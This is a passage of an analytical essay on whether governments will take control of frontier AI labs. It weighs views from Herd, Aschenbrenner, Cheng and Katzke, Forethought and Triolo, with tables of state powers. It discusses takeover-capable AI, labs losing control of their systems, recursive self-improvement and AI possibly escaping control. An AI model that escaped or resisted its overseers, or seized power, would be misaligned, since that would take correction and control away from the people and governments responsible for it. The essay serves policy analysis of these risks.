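# Whether Governments Will Take Control of Frontier AI Labs as AI Grows More Capable

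## What it would mean for a government to control an AI lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. The best known (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) are all private American companies or parts of them. Several are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI and be far more capable than any person or organisation. Since September 2026 the White House has also used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the word may have that broader meaning in official documents.

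Some of the people who build these systems say they might lose control of them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote on 30 November 2026 that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes warnings from lab employees who fear that their newest models are already becoming too powerful to control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also worries that people could misuse AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he thinks it could make possible a "surprise seizure of power", for example through an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders.

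A takeover-capable system is an AI that could seize lasting power over a state, for itself or for whoever directs it. Nobody has shown that one exists. But states claim a monopoly on force within their borders, and a company that built such a system would own something that could break that monopoly, so governments would probably take an interest.

Government control of an AI lab matters because whoever controls the project decides how the system is trained, whom it obeys and what it is used for. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a dispute over use early that year, in which Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly pushed back. State control could make AI safer or more dangerous. Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important*,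 expects it to reduce the number of separate projects, and so the number of chances for an accident or misuse, but also to concentrate power in possibly dangerous hands and make the race between countries more hostile. He does not claim to know which effect is larger.

### Slow and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts years, long enough for outsiders to watch it happen, while a fast one lasts days or weeks. People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors, so each generation could shorten the wait for the next.

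If a lab's system went from human level to superintelligence in a week, officials would have only that week to hear of it, believe it, agree on a response, find a legal basis and get somebody with authority into the building. The outcome would depend on safeguards the lab already had and powers the state had already taken, and the question of whether governments will step in would hardly arise. If the same change took three years, the question would become pressing, because there would be time for hearings, court cases, executive orders and at least one federal election. Herd thinks a takeoff would need to be "quite fast" for a lab to escape the government that has jurisdiction over its staff and leaders, but he attaches the large condition that the whole government has to want control.

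Even an AI takeoff that lasts years may be too fast for a legislature. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same period AI can go from a toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. At the end of November 2026, federal AI legislation had largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A president can act faster by executive order, so a takeoff could leave enough time for the White House to respond but not for Congress.

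A slow takeoff can also go unnoticed, because a lab can train a model and use it internally for months before the public hears about it. Amodei's proposals of 30 November address this. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes risk assessments that would cover internal training and use, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. Whether outsiders can watch a slow takeoff therefore depends partly on what labs have to disclose.

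### Ownership and control

Much of the public argument is about whether AI will be nationalised, meaning that companies or their assets are transferred into state ownership. Ownership is a claim on a company's value, usually with voting rights, whereas control is the final say over its decisions. In an AI lab, the most important decisions are what to train, what to release and to whom, and which uses to allow. The Cairo Review adds custody, which here means holding the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the system.

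Ownership and control of a company are easily separated, even among private owners. Amodei runs Anthropic, though he and six co-founders together own only about 10 percent of it, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A government can exercise control without owning any shares. In 2026, US officials directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of one of Anthropic's most powerful models, over a suspected way around its safeguards. Government ownership can also come with little control. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends public stakes with capped or suspended votes and no power over what the models produce. He also warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may be less willing to investigate it, in which case buying shares would leave the state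 with less control than before.

The table lists forms of state involvement from lightest to heaviest and shows who usually decides what under each. Actual arrangements mix several forms.

| Form of involvement | What the state gets | Who decides on training | Who decides on release | Who decides on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Facts about training runs, test results and incidents | Lab | Lab | Lab |
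| Testing | Its own examination of a model, often before release | Lab | Lab, unless the law adds a veto | Lab |
| A say over releases | Power to delay, restrict or block a release | Lab | Lab proposes, state can refuse | Lab, within any conditions the state sets |
| Priority access | Earlier use, or first place in the queue | Lab | Lab, but the state may get the model first | State for its own work, within the contract or order; lab for other customers |
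| Funding | Influence through the terms of grants, contracts or computing power | Lab, within those terms | Lab, within those terms | Lab, except for work the state pays for |
| Equity stake | A share of the company's value, with or without votes | Lab's managers and board; state only through any votes | The same | The same |
| Golden share | A veto over listed company decisions | Lab, unless the list covers training | Lab, unless the list covers releases | Lab, unless the list covers uses |
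| Direction of research | Power to set the goals and limits of the lab's work | State | Often the state, for work it directs | State for its own programmes, lab for the rest |
| Ownership | The company or its assets | State, or managers it appoints | State, or managers it appoints | State, or managers it appoints |

Control does not rise evenly down the table. A non-voting stake of 5 percent would not change what a lab trains, while a veto over releases, two rows above funding, lets the state stop a product without buying any shares. A golden share is a special share that carries a veto whatever fraction of the company the state owns. How much control it gives depends almost entirely on which decisions the veto covers. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel covers only some corporate decisions.

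Mandatory testing can give a government little control over a lab. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a scheme that would require labs to submit models for evaluation before release. The evaluator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests frontier models by agreement with the labs. CAISI could not block a release, and the lab could go ahead if CAISI had not finished by a deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, it could do little more than delay releases.

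A government with a say only over releases could act too late, because a takeover-capable system could be dangerous inside the lab's own data centre before anyone proposes to release it. In June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment, modelled on the agency that certifies aircraft. By November, he wanted it to be able to block training too, under certain conditions.

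Pre-release access means the government uses or tests a model before the public can. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day version, which the Cairo Review describes as state access without formal state control. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a stronger instrument for priority, as it lets the president put government orders first and direct the supply of critical goods. The act fits more than one row of the table, because the Biden administration relied on it in 2023 for a much lighter measure, requiring developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters.

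Some forms of government pressure don't fit in the table, such as a supply-chain-risk designation. This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers US defence systems, and it restricts the supplier's use in defence work. It doesn't let officials make any of the lab's decisions, but a lab with defence customers may change its decisions to avoid being designated. When measures of all these kinds accumulate on a company that remains privately owned, the result is soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review argues this is already under way in the United States, and that what is contested is "no longer ownership but authority".

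### Where the labs stand in December 2026

All the leading American labs remain in private ownership, and they are very large. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at an opening value of around $2 trillion, counting shares not yet issued, and its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The shares ended the day lower but still 17% above the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing. A November funding round, which included a syndicate from the United Arab Emirates, valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (NDTV, 2026). xAI has merged with SpaceX, which listed in June, and the Saudi company Humain bought a significant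 minority holding in xAI before the merger, according to *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (Nairametrics, 2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (CBS News, 2026) cites a Cato Institute count of the US government's holdings, but its examples are mostly makers of chips, steel and minerals, and none is a frontier lab. The government's ties to the labs consist mainly of contracts and voluntary undertakings. The National Security Agency reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, CAISI tests models by agreement, and six technology companies signed the White House Accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would set the pace of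 training and deployment itself and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which reproduces his message.

### Will the state act, in time, and to any effect?

Herd reports meeting many people in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) who are certain that government will not intervene in time to matter, and others equally certain that it will. They probably disagree partly because they are answering different questions, since people often treat three separate questions as one.

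Whether a government acts at all depends on its motives and politics. It may see a danger clearly and still hold back because it fears something else more. President Trump, for example, has argued that rules should be lighter because China might otherwise catch up.

Whether a government will act in time depends on its goal. To keep control of an AI system, it has to act before the system can resist. To keep such systems in few hands, which is Herd's main concern, it has to act earlier, before the methods and weights spread to places where it has no authority. A government could therefore act a year before a system is able to resist and still be too late to prevent the spread.

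Even if a government acts, it may not gain real control. In the short post *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?*, Herd observes that governments do not have to make AGI to control it, since they still have the monopoly on force. This is a good argument about companies. A lab's leaders might pretend to comply while hiding their progress, or fight in court, but Herd thinks neither would work against a determined government. The argument is weaker for the AI systems themselves, because police can secure a building and a court can replace a board, but neither makes an AI obey. If the lab's own engineers cannot control what they have built, officials who take over the lab will have the same problem and will probably rely on the same engineers to solve it.

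## The view that states will take control before AI can resist them

Several writers expect a government to take charge of the leading AI project before its systems can resist. An early version of this view appears in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Carrigan (2023) quotes in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. Bostrom thought intelligence agencies would probably start watching AI researchers once leading scientists widely believed that superintelligence might be close. Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized".

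Carrigan finds this politically naive, partly because Bostrom seems to assume that technology firms have no ties to the security state already. If those ties exist, they should help agencies see what the labs are doing. Bostrom worried that AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer, but frontier models now need far more. By spring 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, and agencies could easily find a project of that size.

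### Herd's argument

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, made the case in a short post in 2024 and returned to it in March 2025, in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Progress will be gradual and visible. AGI is an abstract idea for most people now, but steadily better systems will give them more and more evidence. Herd thinks people pay attention to whatever might kill them or make them rich.
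2. Security officials will notice, even if politicians do not. Herd thinks politicians could well miss the implications until it is too late. On whether everybody in national security could miss them, his answer is "No way."
3. A state does not have to build AGI to control it, because it can use force against the people who do. A lab that moved abroad would only change "which guys with guns" took over.
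4. The law will not stop the state. Herd thinks existing laws are broad enough to threaten a lab with, and that governments change or ignore laws when a matter seems urgent. He imagines Congress rushing through a "nice demigod, we'll take it" bill.
5. So the state will have control before AGI becomes superintelligence.

Herd expects officials to want AGI as a route to power, as they wanted nuclear weapons, and doubts that moral duty would move them. The argument does not depend on officials worrying about AI escaping human control. The record he cites of government control over technology is mixed. He says government dramatically slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, moderately slowed the spread of missile technology, and tried but failed to control cryptography. Cryptography may be the closest match to AI, since people can copy a model's weights as they can copy cryptographic software.

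Herd's legal argument is weaker. He says he is no expert, and he checked his view with two chatbots, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5, which listed laws that courts could apply if they took AGI seriously. He relies more on the observation that governments do what they want in a perceived crisis. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a similar point in *AI 132 Part 2*. He thinks the US government's treatment of the chipmaker Intel showed that it can suddenly break norms and take things even in normal times, so nobody should trust it to leave the labs alone when AGI is close. Herd also thinks that Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization*, which predicts that control will grow gradually, overestimates how hard the labs would be to control.

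### Informal pressure

Herd agrees with sceptics that outright nationalisation is too clumsy to be realistic, particularly if AGI arrives soon, but he thinks governments don't need it to take control. In his 2024 post, control begins when "a couple of guys with guns" turn up at the company and tell it that the government wants a say in all consequential decisions.

In the politer 2025 version, two officials visit each leading lab and explain that their bosses would like to follow its progress towards AGI. They say the visit is unofficial and they hope to keep it that way, because involving Congress or the president would be a circus. They would probably also mention what could happen to a lab that refused. Their role grows as AGI gets closer, until the state openly takes partial or complete control. Herd doubts that intelligence agencies would send the officials, given the limits on their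 activities inside the United States, but he thinks the armed forces and many parts of the executive branch would have a legitimate reason to.

A visit requires no statute, budget or public debate, so it could happen within days of a decision to make one. The public might never learn of it, which makes the claim difficult to check from outside. When Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, Herd thought officials might already be monitoring the company. He also acknowledged that OpenAI might simply be trying to head off concerns about its security.

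The one good public example so far is from spring 2026, when the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, its powerful model capable of hacking. Transformer points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a deployment and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though this would have harmed its relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

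This is close to what Herd described, but the request was fairly easy to grant. Officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government, so the company may have given up little by agreeing. The request also concerned who could use a finished model, whereas the officials Herd describes would want a say in how a lab trains its systems and keeps them under control. The Mythos episode does not show a lab giving way on either.

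### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, expects a US government AGI effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. He makes this forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024. He calls it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

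In his account, leading scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration makes the danger plain, perhaps an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks a critical system by itself. He thinks the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs is fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger for government action. The Pentagon and Congress then start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The labs merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site.

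The state would mainly take over the direction of research, and the companies might still be privately owned afterwards. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud providers. He says the project might involve literal nationalisation but does not have to, so Dubach goes too far in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* when he describes the plan as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.

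He gives several reasons for expecting this:

- Superintelligence would probably make the existing US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so it would become the country's most important defence project.
- A private company probably could not protect its weights from an all-out Chinese effort to steal them. Aschenbrenner thinks this is in some sense enough to require a government project by itself.
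- A chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas the armed forces have a chain of command that has held up for a long time.
- Competition would push the labs to take risks with safety, and ordinary regulation would be too slow once the situation was changing every week.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is about what will happen, but these are mostly reasons why a government project would be necessary. They support a prediction only if officials accept them and decide that a merged project is the right response.

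He cites two cases in which the US government was slow to act and then moved very fast as evidence that officials will change their minds. In late February 2020 few people in authority took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to the president about it in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and a full-scale effort began only in December 1941. But a two-year delay may do much more harm with AI, because AI, unlike uranium, becomes more capable while officials ignore it.

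The table compares his dated forecasts with the position in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Aschenbrenner's date | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026 or 2027 | Partly true: some officials are alarmed, but the president opposes binding rules |
| A government project is under way | Between late 2026 and 2028 | No public sign of one, and the labs still compete with each other |
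| An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

The period in which he expected the project has only just begun, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. Something like the shocks he expected has begun to happen. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

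The trigger Aschenbrenner thought most about, Chinese theft of model weights, may also have occurred. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American labs. If he is right, the theft has happened without the public discovery that Aschenbrenner expected would prompt Washington to act.

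This view mainly lacks evidence of any move towards a merger between the government and the labs. Google, OpenAI and xAI have all agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, which looks like ordinary defence contracting. These deals cover the use of models and do not put the Pentagon in charge of building them.

Aschenbrenner's predicted dates for a government project also depend on his predicted dates for AGI. Two months after his essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that its case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI comes later than Aschenbrenner expected, a government project could too, even if his account of the politics is right.

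### Why a company is unlikely to outgrow its own state

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, starts from a different worry, that the first project to build AGI might end up ruling the world. In Forethought's account, whoever runs the project decides whom the AGI obeys. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to raise its own army, disarm everyone else and stop any rival from catching up.

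Forethought thinks a private company is the developer least likely to get that far. The company's own government starts with much more armed force, can monitor the company, and can seize it (or threaten to) once it is clearly becoming extremely powerful. A project run by a national government has nobody above it to do the same, although other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. Forethought therefore expects that if a private lab gets to AGI first, the state will step in and end up running a project it set up hastily and without other countries.

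Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and the part about monitoring needs more support. A company's directors also have the right to monitor its chief executive, yet the same note warns that he might outwit them or collude with them. Unlike a board, a government has soldiers, but they are useful only if someone realises in time that they are needed.

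A forum post of July 2026 makes a similar point against AI researchers, arguing that they picture a game between companies in which governments are "part of the scenery". It says researchers often join the lab they regard as the good guys, hoping to help it win. But winning would achieve little if somebody else could release a dangerous AI a month later, so the winner would have to stop every other irresponsible project on Earth. That would require control over every government, and the writer asks why governments would allow it. This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on one company acting alone, but weaker evidence that governments will step in early, since they might object only after they had lost the power to act.

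### From noticing to acting

Herd's conclusion requires officials to act on what they notice, but his second premise is only that they will notice it. His argument depends mostly on the step from noticing to acting.

By December 2026, Washington had heard both Anthropic and OpenAI call for limits on what they build. Yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, Ya Libnan reported "no new laws, no real enforcement", only the voluntary White House Accord. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Officials can therefore understand the warning and still treat it as a bid for commercial advantage.

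Congress is also far from the rapid bipartisan takeover that Herd imagined. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he expects to be fairly hard at today's level of concern. He reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, so public opinion is not the obstacle.

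Herd has a reasonable answer to this. He always expected the prospect of power to move governments much more than fear of AI would, and the White House did step in over Mythos, a model it wanted to use itself. On his account, the lack of new laws may only mean that officials do not yet see how much power AGI would bring. But this makes his view hard to test, because the same explanation would fit any failure to act.

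In an online exchange about the same problem, one commenter agreed that the US government would act if there were a consensus, but feared that the situation would be messy and different groups would tell different stories about it. Another replied that people will get to talk to fully human-level AIs before any AI is smart enough to take over, and that this will persuade them in a way abstract arguments can't. The first commenter thought this reply was overconfident.

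A reader of Herd's 2024 post raised a different objection, that technology companies may have power over politicians. Politicians have to win elections, and companies can adjust their algorithms to show voters more bad news about one candidate and more good news about the other. The reader thought that when social networks banned Trump, every politician learned that they could be next. The reader also thought that both parties would have to prepare a takeover in secret, while the companies that carry their messages could use AI to look for signs of it.

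Herd agreed that Google and Meta might have such influence, but replied that OpenAI and Anthropic do not control any media. He also thought a takeover would need neither bipartisan support nor secrecy, because existing security law would probably be enough and Congress could pass any new law in the open.

His reply deals fairly well with secrecy but is too narrow about influence. Elon Musk controls xAI and the social network X. When a reader of the 2025 post commented that Musk had positioned himself to win whether or not governments took control, Herd said he hadn't thought about Musk's influence. Companies can also affect elections without owning media. Transformer, citing the Tech Oversight Project, reported that a political fund backed by Meta and Google spent $2.4 million in four days on California legislative races.

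This influence does not always work against state control, since some labs now want binding rules. But asking Congress for a regulator is very different from letting officials run the company, and Amodei has promised not to give in to political pressure.

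## The view that control will grow by steps, without ownership

Deric Cheng, an AI governance researcher at Convergence Analysis, and Corin Katzke also expect the US government to gain control of the frontier labs, but they don't think it will have to own or merge them. They published *Soft Nationalization* on 27 August 2024, less than three months after Aschenbrenner's essay and partly in reply to it.

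Cheng and Katzke assume that the US government wants to stay ahead of its rivals in military power and technology. As AI comes to matter more for both, they expect officials to want more control over the labs and to take it gradually, as particular worries come up. But because the government wants to stay ahead, they expect it to refuse to slow its own labs unless an international agreement also binds rivals such as China. On their account, state control could grow a great deal without slowing AI development.

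### Why they doubt a merger

Cheng and Katzke think frontier AI is unlike nuclear research or any industry a state has nationalised. By their 2024 figures, the field had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and its effects reached across the economy. Google and Meta, which own labs, were each worth over $1 trillion. The government could try to take only the labs, but these companies have built their plans around their AI models, so shareholders would lose heavily and fight back. Many versions of a full takeover would also have to include Nvidia, which then had about 80 percent of the AI chip market and was worth $3 trillion.

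Those who hold this view also doubt that officials would want to merge the labs. US policymakers have tended to favour private enterprise since the 1980s, and a merger would end the competition between companies that is arguably one reason for the American lead in AI. If lighter measures can meet the government's security needs, it has little reason to accept the lawsuits and disruption of a merger.

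The argument about size has held up, as Anthropic's listing showed, but it is stronger against purchase than against compulsion, because a government can order a lab to do something without buying it. Cheng and Katzke differ from Aschenbrenner mainly on whether the labs will end up in one project. In a footnote to *Soft Nationalization*, they acknowledge that he allows for defence contracts and voluntary agreements.

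### What the state could use instead

The paper lists thirteen sets of policy levers, covering management, operations, security and finance. Each set runs from mild to severe. Five examples show how much the levers differ in what they leave to the company:

- Resident officials. The government stations permanent liaisons inside a lab, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its inspectors at power plants. It sees what the lab is doing from day to day, but the company keeps every decision.
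- Security clearances. The state vets key researchers and can go on monitoring them, and harsher versions restrict their travel. The company still sets the research, with less freedom over whom it can employ. At the extreme the government assigns the staff itself, which Cheng and Katzke admit would mean conscription.
- Approval of large training runs. A lab needs permission before it starts a run above a set amount of computing power or data. The state can refuse the biggest projects, while the company designs its own runs and does as it likes below the threshold. If training methods become more efficient, a fixed threshold will catch less.
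- Allocation of computing power. The mild version makes companies report their chips. In a severe version, a central body approves every large use of computing power. The company keeps its staff, methods and customers but can't train anything big without official consent.
- Seats on the board. One voting seat gives the government information and a voice. A majority gives it the company's decisions, even if private investors still own all the shares.

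Cheng and Katzke expect the government to combine levers like these until its security concerns are met, and to nationalise labs fully only as a last resort. They illustrate this with three invented scenarios. In one, set in late 2029, US intelligence learns that China is building swarms of AI-controlled drones. Washington responds with a military development partnership, mandatory clearances, permits for advanced chips, limits on sharing research abroad, and government directors on the labs' boards. Only the third scenario, set in 2035, ends in a full purchase. The government buys a biotech start-up whose AI can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups, and such a company would be far easier to buy than a frontier lab.

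The scenarios aren't meant as predictions. Still, in all three the government acts only after something has alarmed it. Waiting may be good enough when the cause of alarm is an exodus of researchers or a foreign drone programme, but it is risky when the cause is a lab's own model.

### Three stages and four triggers

*Soft Nationalization* lists options a government could choose from but says little about the order in which it would use them. Paul Triolo, who writes about technology policy in the United States and China, suggests an order in his essay for the Summer 2026 issue of The Cairo Review. He expects the state to begin with visibility, then move to conditional permission and finally to operational integration. In his view, seizure becomes a serious option only if those stages disappoint the government or a crisis interrupts them.

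He expects Washington to stay indirect for as long as it can, because a takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, competition law and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly. The likely result resembles the defence industry, where companies remain private but staff hold clearances and the government comes first in a crisis. Triolo thinks disputes over particular models will do more than legislation to bring this about, since each dispute gives agencies a reason to ask for more power. He names four triggers that could push Washington to the third stage or beyond:

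- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in hacking, biology or autonomous research.
- Officials lose visibility, because they learn of a training run or a jump in capability too late or can't evaluate it themselves.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Suppose a lab finishes training a model, and its own testers find that the model can break into the software that runs power grids and water plants.

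At first the government would mostly seek information. The lab would have to report the result, and government testers, probably from CAISI, would try the model themselves. Officials would ask which computing clusters hold copies of the weights and how well the lab protects them. The lab would still decide whether to release the model. If the government's tests confirmed the result, and the lab itself said that a general release would be unsafe, the model would have crossed a recognised threshold. Officials would be even more alarmed if they learned that the lab had been using the model internally for two months before telling them.

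The state would then start attaching conditions. It might let the lab serve only grid operators and makers of critical software, require it to check who its users are and monitor what they do, and forbid it to publish the weights. It would probably also ask for access to the next training run. The cloud company that hosts the model could become a kind of regulator by telling officials directly if it finds a way around the safeguards, as Amazon's cloud business reportedly did over Fable 5. The lab would still own the model, sell its older models and choose its next project.

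Next, the armed forces would begin to rely on the model, first to find weaknesses in American networks and later to plan attacks on foreign ones. Commanders who depended on the model wouldn't want its supplier to be able to withdraw it. News that China had connected a similar model to its own military would add to the pressure for government control. The lab would develop a classified version in a secure building, using staff with security clearances, and the government would direct part of the lab's computing capacity. The company would keep its shareholders and civilian customers, but much of its work would follow the government's priorities.

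The government might consider seizure if the lab then refused a military use that officials thought essential, or if somebody used a stolen copy of its model to black out a city. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. Triolo reads this as early contingency planning, not immediate policy.

Events are unlikely to follow these stages in order. In 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, which looks like the third stage, while the June executive order rejected the licensing that would belong to the second. Escalation could also slow down because, if the US government restricts American models at short notice, foreign customers have a reason to choose Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

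A bigger problem is that the state in this example always responds to a model that already exists. Each stage gives it more say over who uses that model and for what, but very little over what the lab trains next. Triolo's own timeline makes this more worrying, because he expects the pressures on the labs to converge in the late 2020s but thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. If he is right about both, officials could still be negotiating conditions on one model after the lab has built several better ones.

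### How much control the state would want

Herd mostly liked Cheng and Katzke's paper, and commented that a false choice between nationalised and autonomous labs had misled people. He objected, in an addition to *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?*, that the paper makes the labs sound harder to control than they are. A government that relied on the informal pressure Herd describes could skip most of Triolo's stages.

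Replying to Herd's comment, Cheng agreed with the general view but thought it unlikely that politicians would go from ordinary regulation to full nationalisation within a couple of months, even in a fast takeoff. He found it at least as likely that government involvement would grow over two to five years, and that whether it ended in nationalisation would probably depend on how well the milder measures worked. The two therefore disagree more about how many intermediate steps the state will try first than about whether it can control a lab.

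A reader called Akash argued that the paper's case against full nationalisation treated AI as a normal technology. He expected that if the government became very concerned about superintelligence, it would find a way past the economic and legal obstacles and nationalise the labs, or do something indistinguishable from that in practice.

Cheng answered that the state probably wants only certain kinds of control. It could have a large say over cybersecurity, weapons development and efforts to keep technology from China, while leaving commercial uses mostly to the company. Ownership would then add little and create major legal and political problems. He conceded that a sufficiently motivated government might still choose ownership.

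This reply depends on military and civilian AI being separate products, and with a general-purpose model they may not be. The system that writes a bank's software may also be able to attack a power grid. A lab could also lose control of a system during training, before anyone has sorted its uses into military and civilian. Cheng and Katzke list loss of control among the outcomes Washington would want to prevent, but control over uses would not be enough to prevent it. The state would need authority over training, which it could get through licensing or the allocation of computing power, without buying a share. Cheng may therefore be right about ownership but underestimate how much control a worried government would want.

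### What would prove the thesis wrong

Soft nationalisation covers so much that it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. The paper's levers range from one-off contracts and reporting rules to the government buying the whole company. A few small measures from Washington would count as the start of the process, and even the seizure of a lab would fit, because the paper allows for the milder measures failing.

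One reader objected that contracts and some kinds of oversight shouldn't count as nationalisation, because governments regulate most industries heavily without anyone calling them nationalised. The reply accepted this and admitted that the label doesn't fit every case. Opponents of regulation also stretch the word. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, associates "AI nationalization" with review procedures, licensing and compliance rules, all of which already apply to the drug industry, which is not nationalised.

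The thesis includes one claim that could be proven false, that government control will rise as AI becomes more capable. Cheng and Katzke would be wrong if models kept improving for years while Washington repealed its reporting rules and let CAISI weaken. But even if control does rise, the state might still have very little of it.

A stricter test of control is whether the state can stop or redirect a training run against the company's will. Training produces the capabilities that other controls are meant to contain, and a company can accept a lot of supervision while keeping the final say over what it trains. The state passes this test only if its order takes effect before the run ends and officials can check that the lab has obeyed, since the lab could otherwise continue in another data centre.

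Reporting rules, resident officials and clearances fail this test, although resident officials would help with the checking. Approval of large runs passes in part if officials can withdraw permission midway, because the state can then stop a run but not redirect it. Central allocation of computing power does better, since officials can cut off the machines or make access depend on changes to the run. A majority on the board, unlike a single seat, passes completely because directors can replace managers who refuse. By this standard, neither the White House's request over Mythos nor the restriction on Fable 5 amounted to control of a lab.

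The test is hard to apply from outside, because when a company agrees to every request, outsiders can't tell whether officials could have forced it to. Herd's two visitors might be able to stop a run without any written rule. But the test could still show that the stepwise view is wrong. If involvement grows over the two to five years Cheng suggested, counting from the paper's publication, somebody in government should be able to stop a training run by about 2029. If a lab trains an AGI and nobody in government could have stopped the training, control will have grown too slowly, however many rules the lab was following.

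## The view that governments will stay out or act too late

Some writers doubt that governments will be able to stop a training run when it matters, and they give two independent arguments. The first is that governments will leave the labs alone, because they can buy the AI they need or because officials will never agree that there is a danger. The second is that a government could take over a lab too late. Once AI systems do most of the research, it could own the company and still not control what the company builds. The second argument could hold even if the first fails, so Herd could be right that the state will act but wrong that acting will give it control.

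### Why a government might be content to buy AI

About a month after Aschenbrenner's essay came out, Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, replied with *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* (2024). He accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises, including that spending, computing power and algorithmic efficiency will each grow about a hundredfold, that this will be enough to produce AGI, and that militaries will need it. But he denies that a Manhattan Project has to follow.

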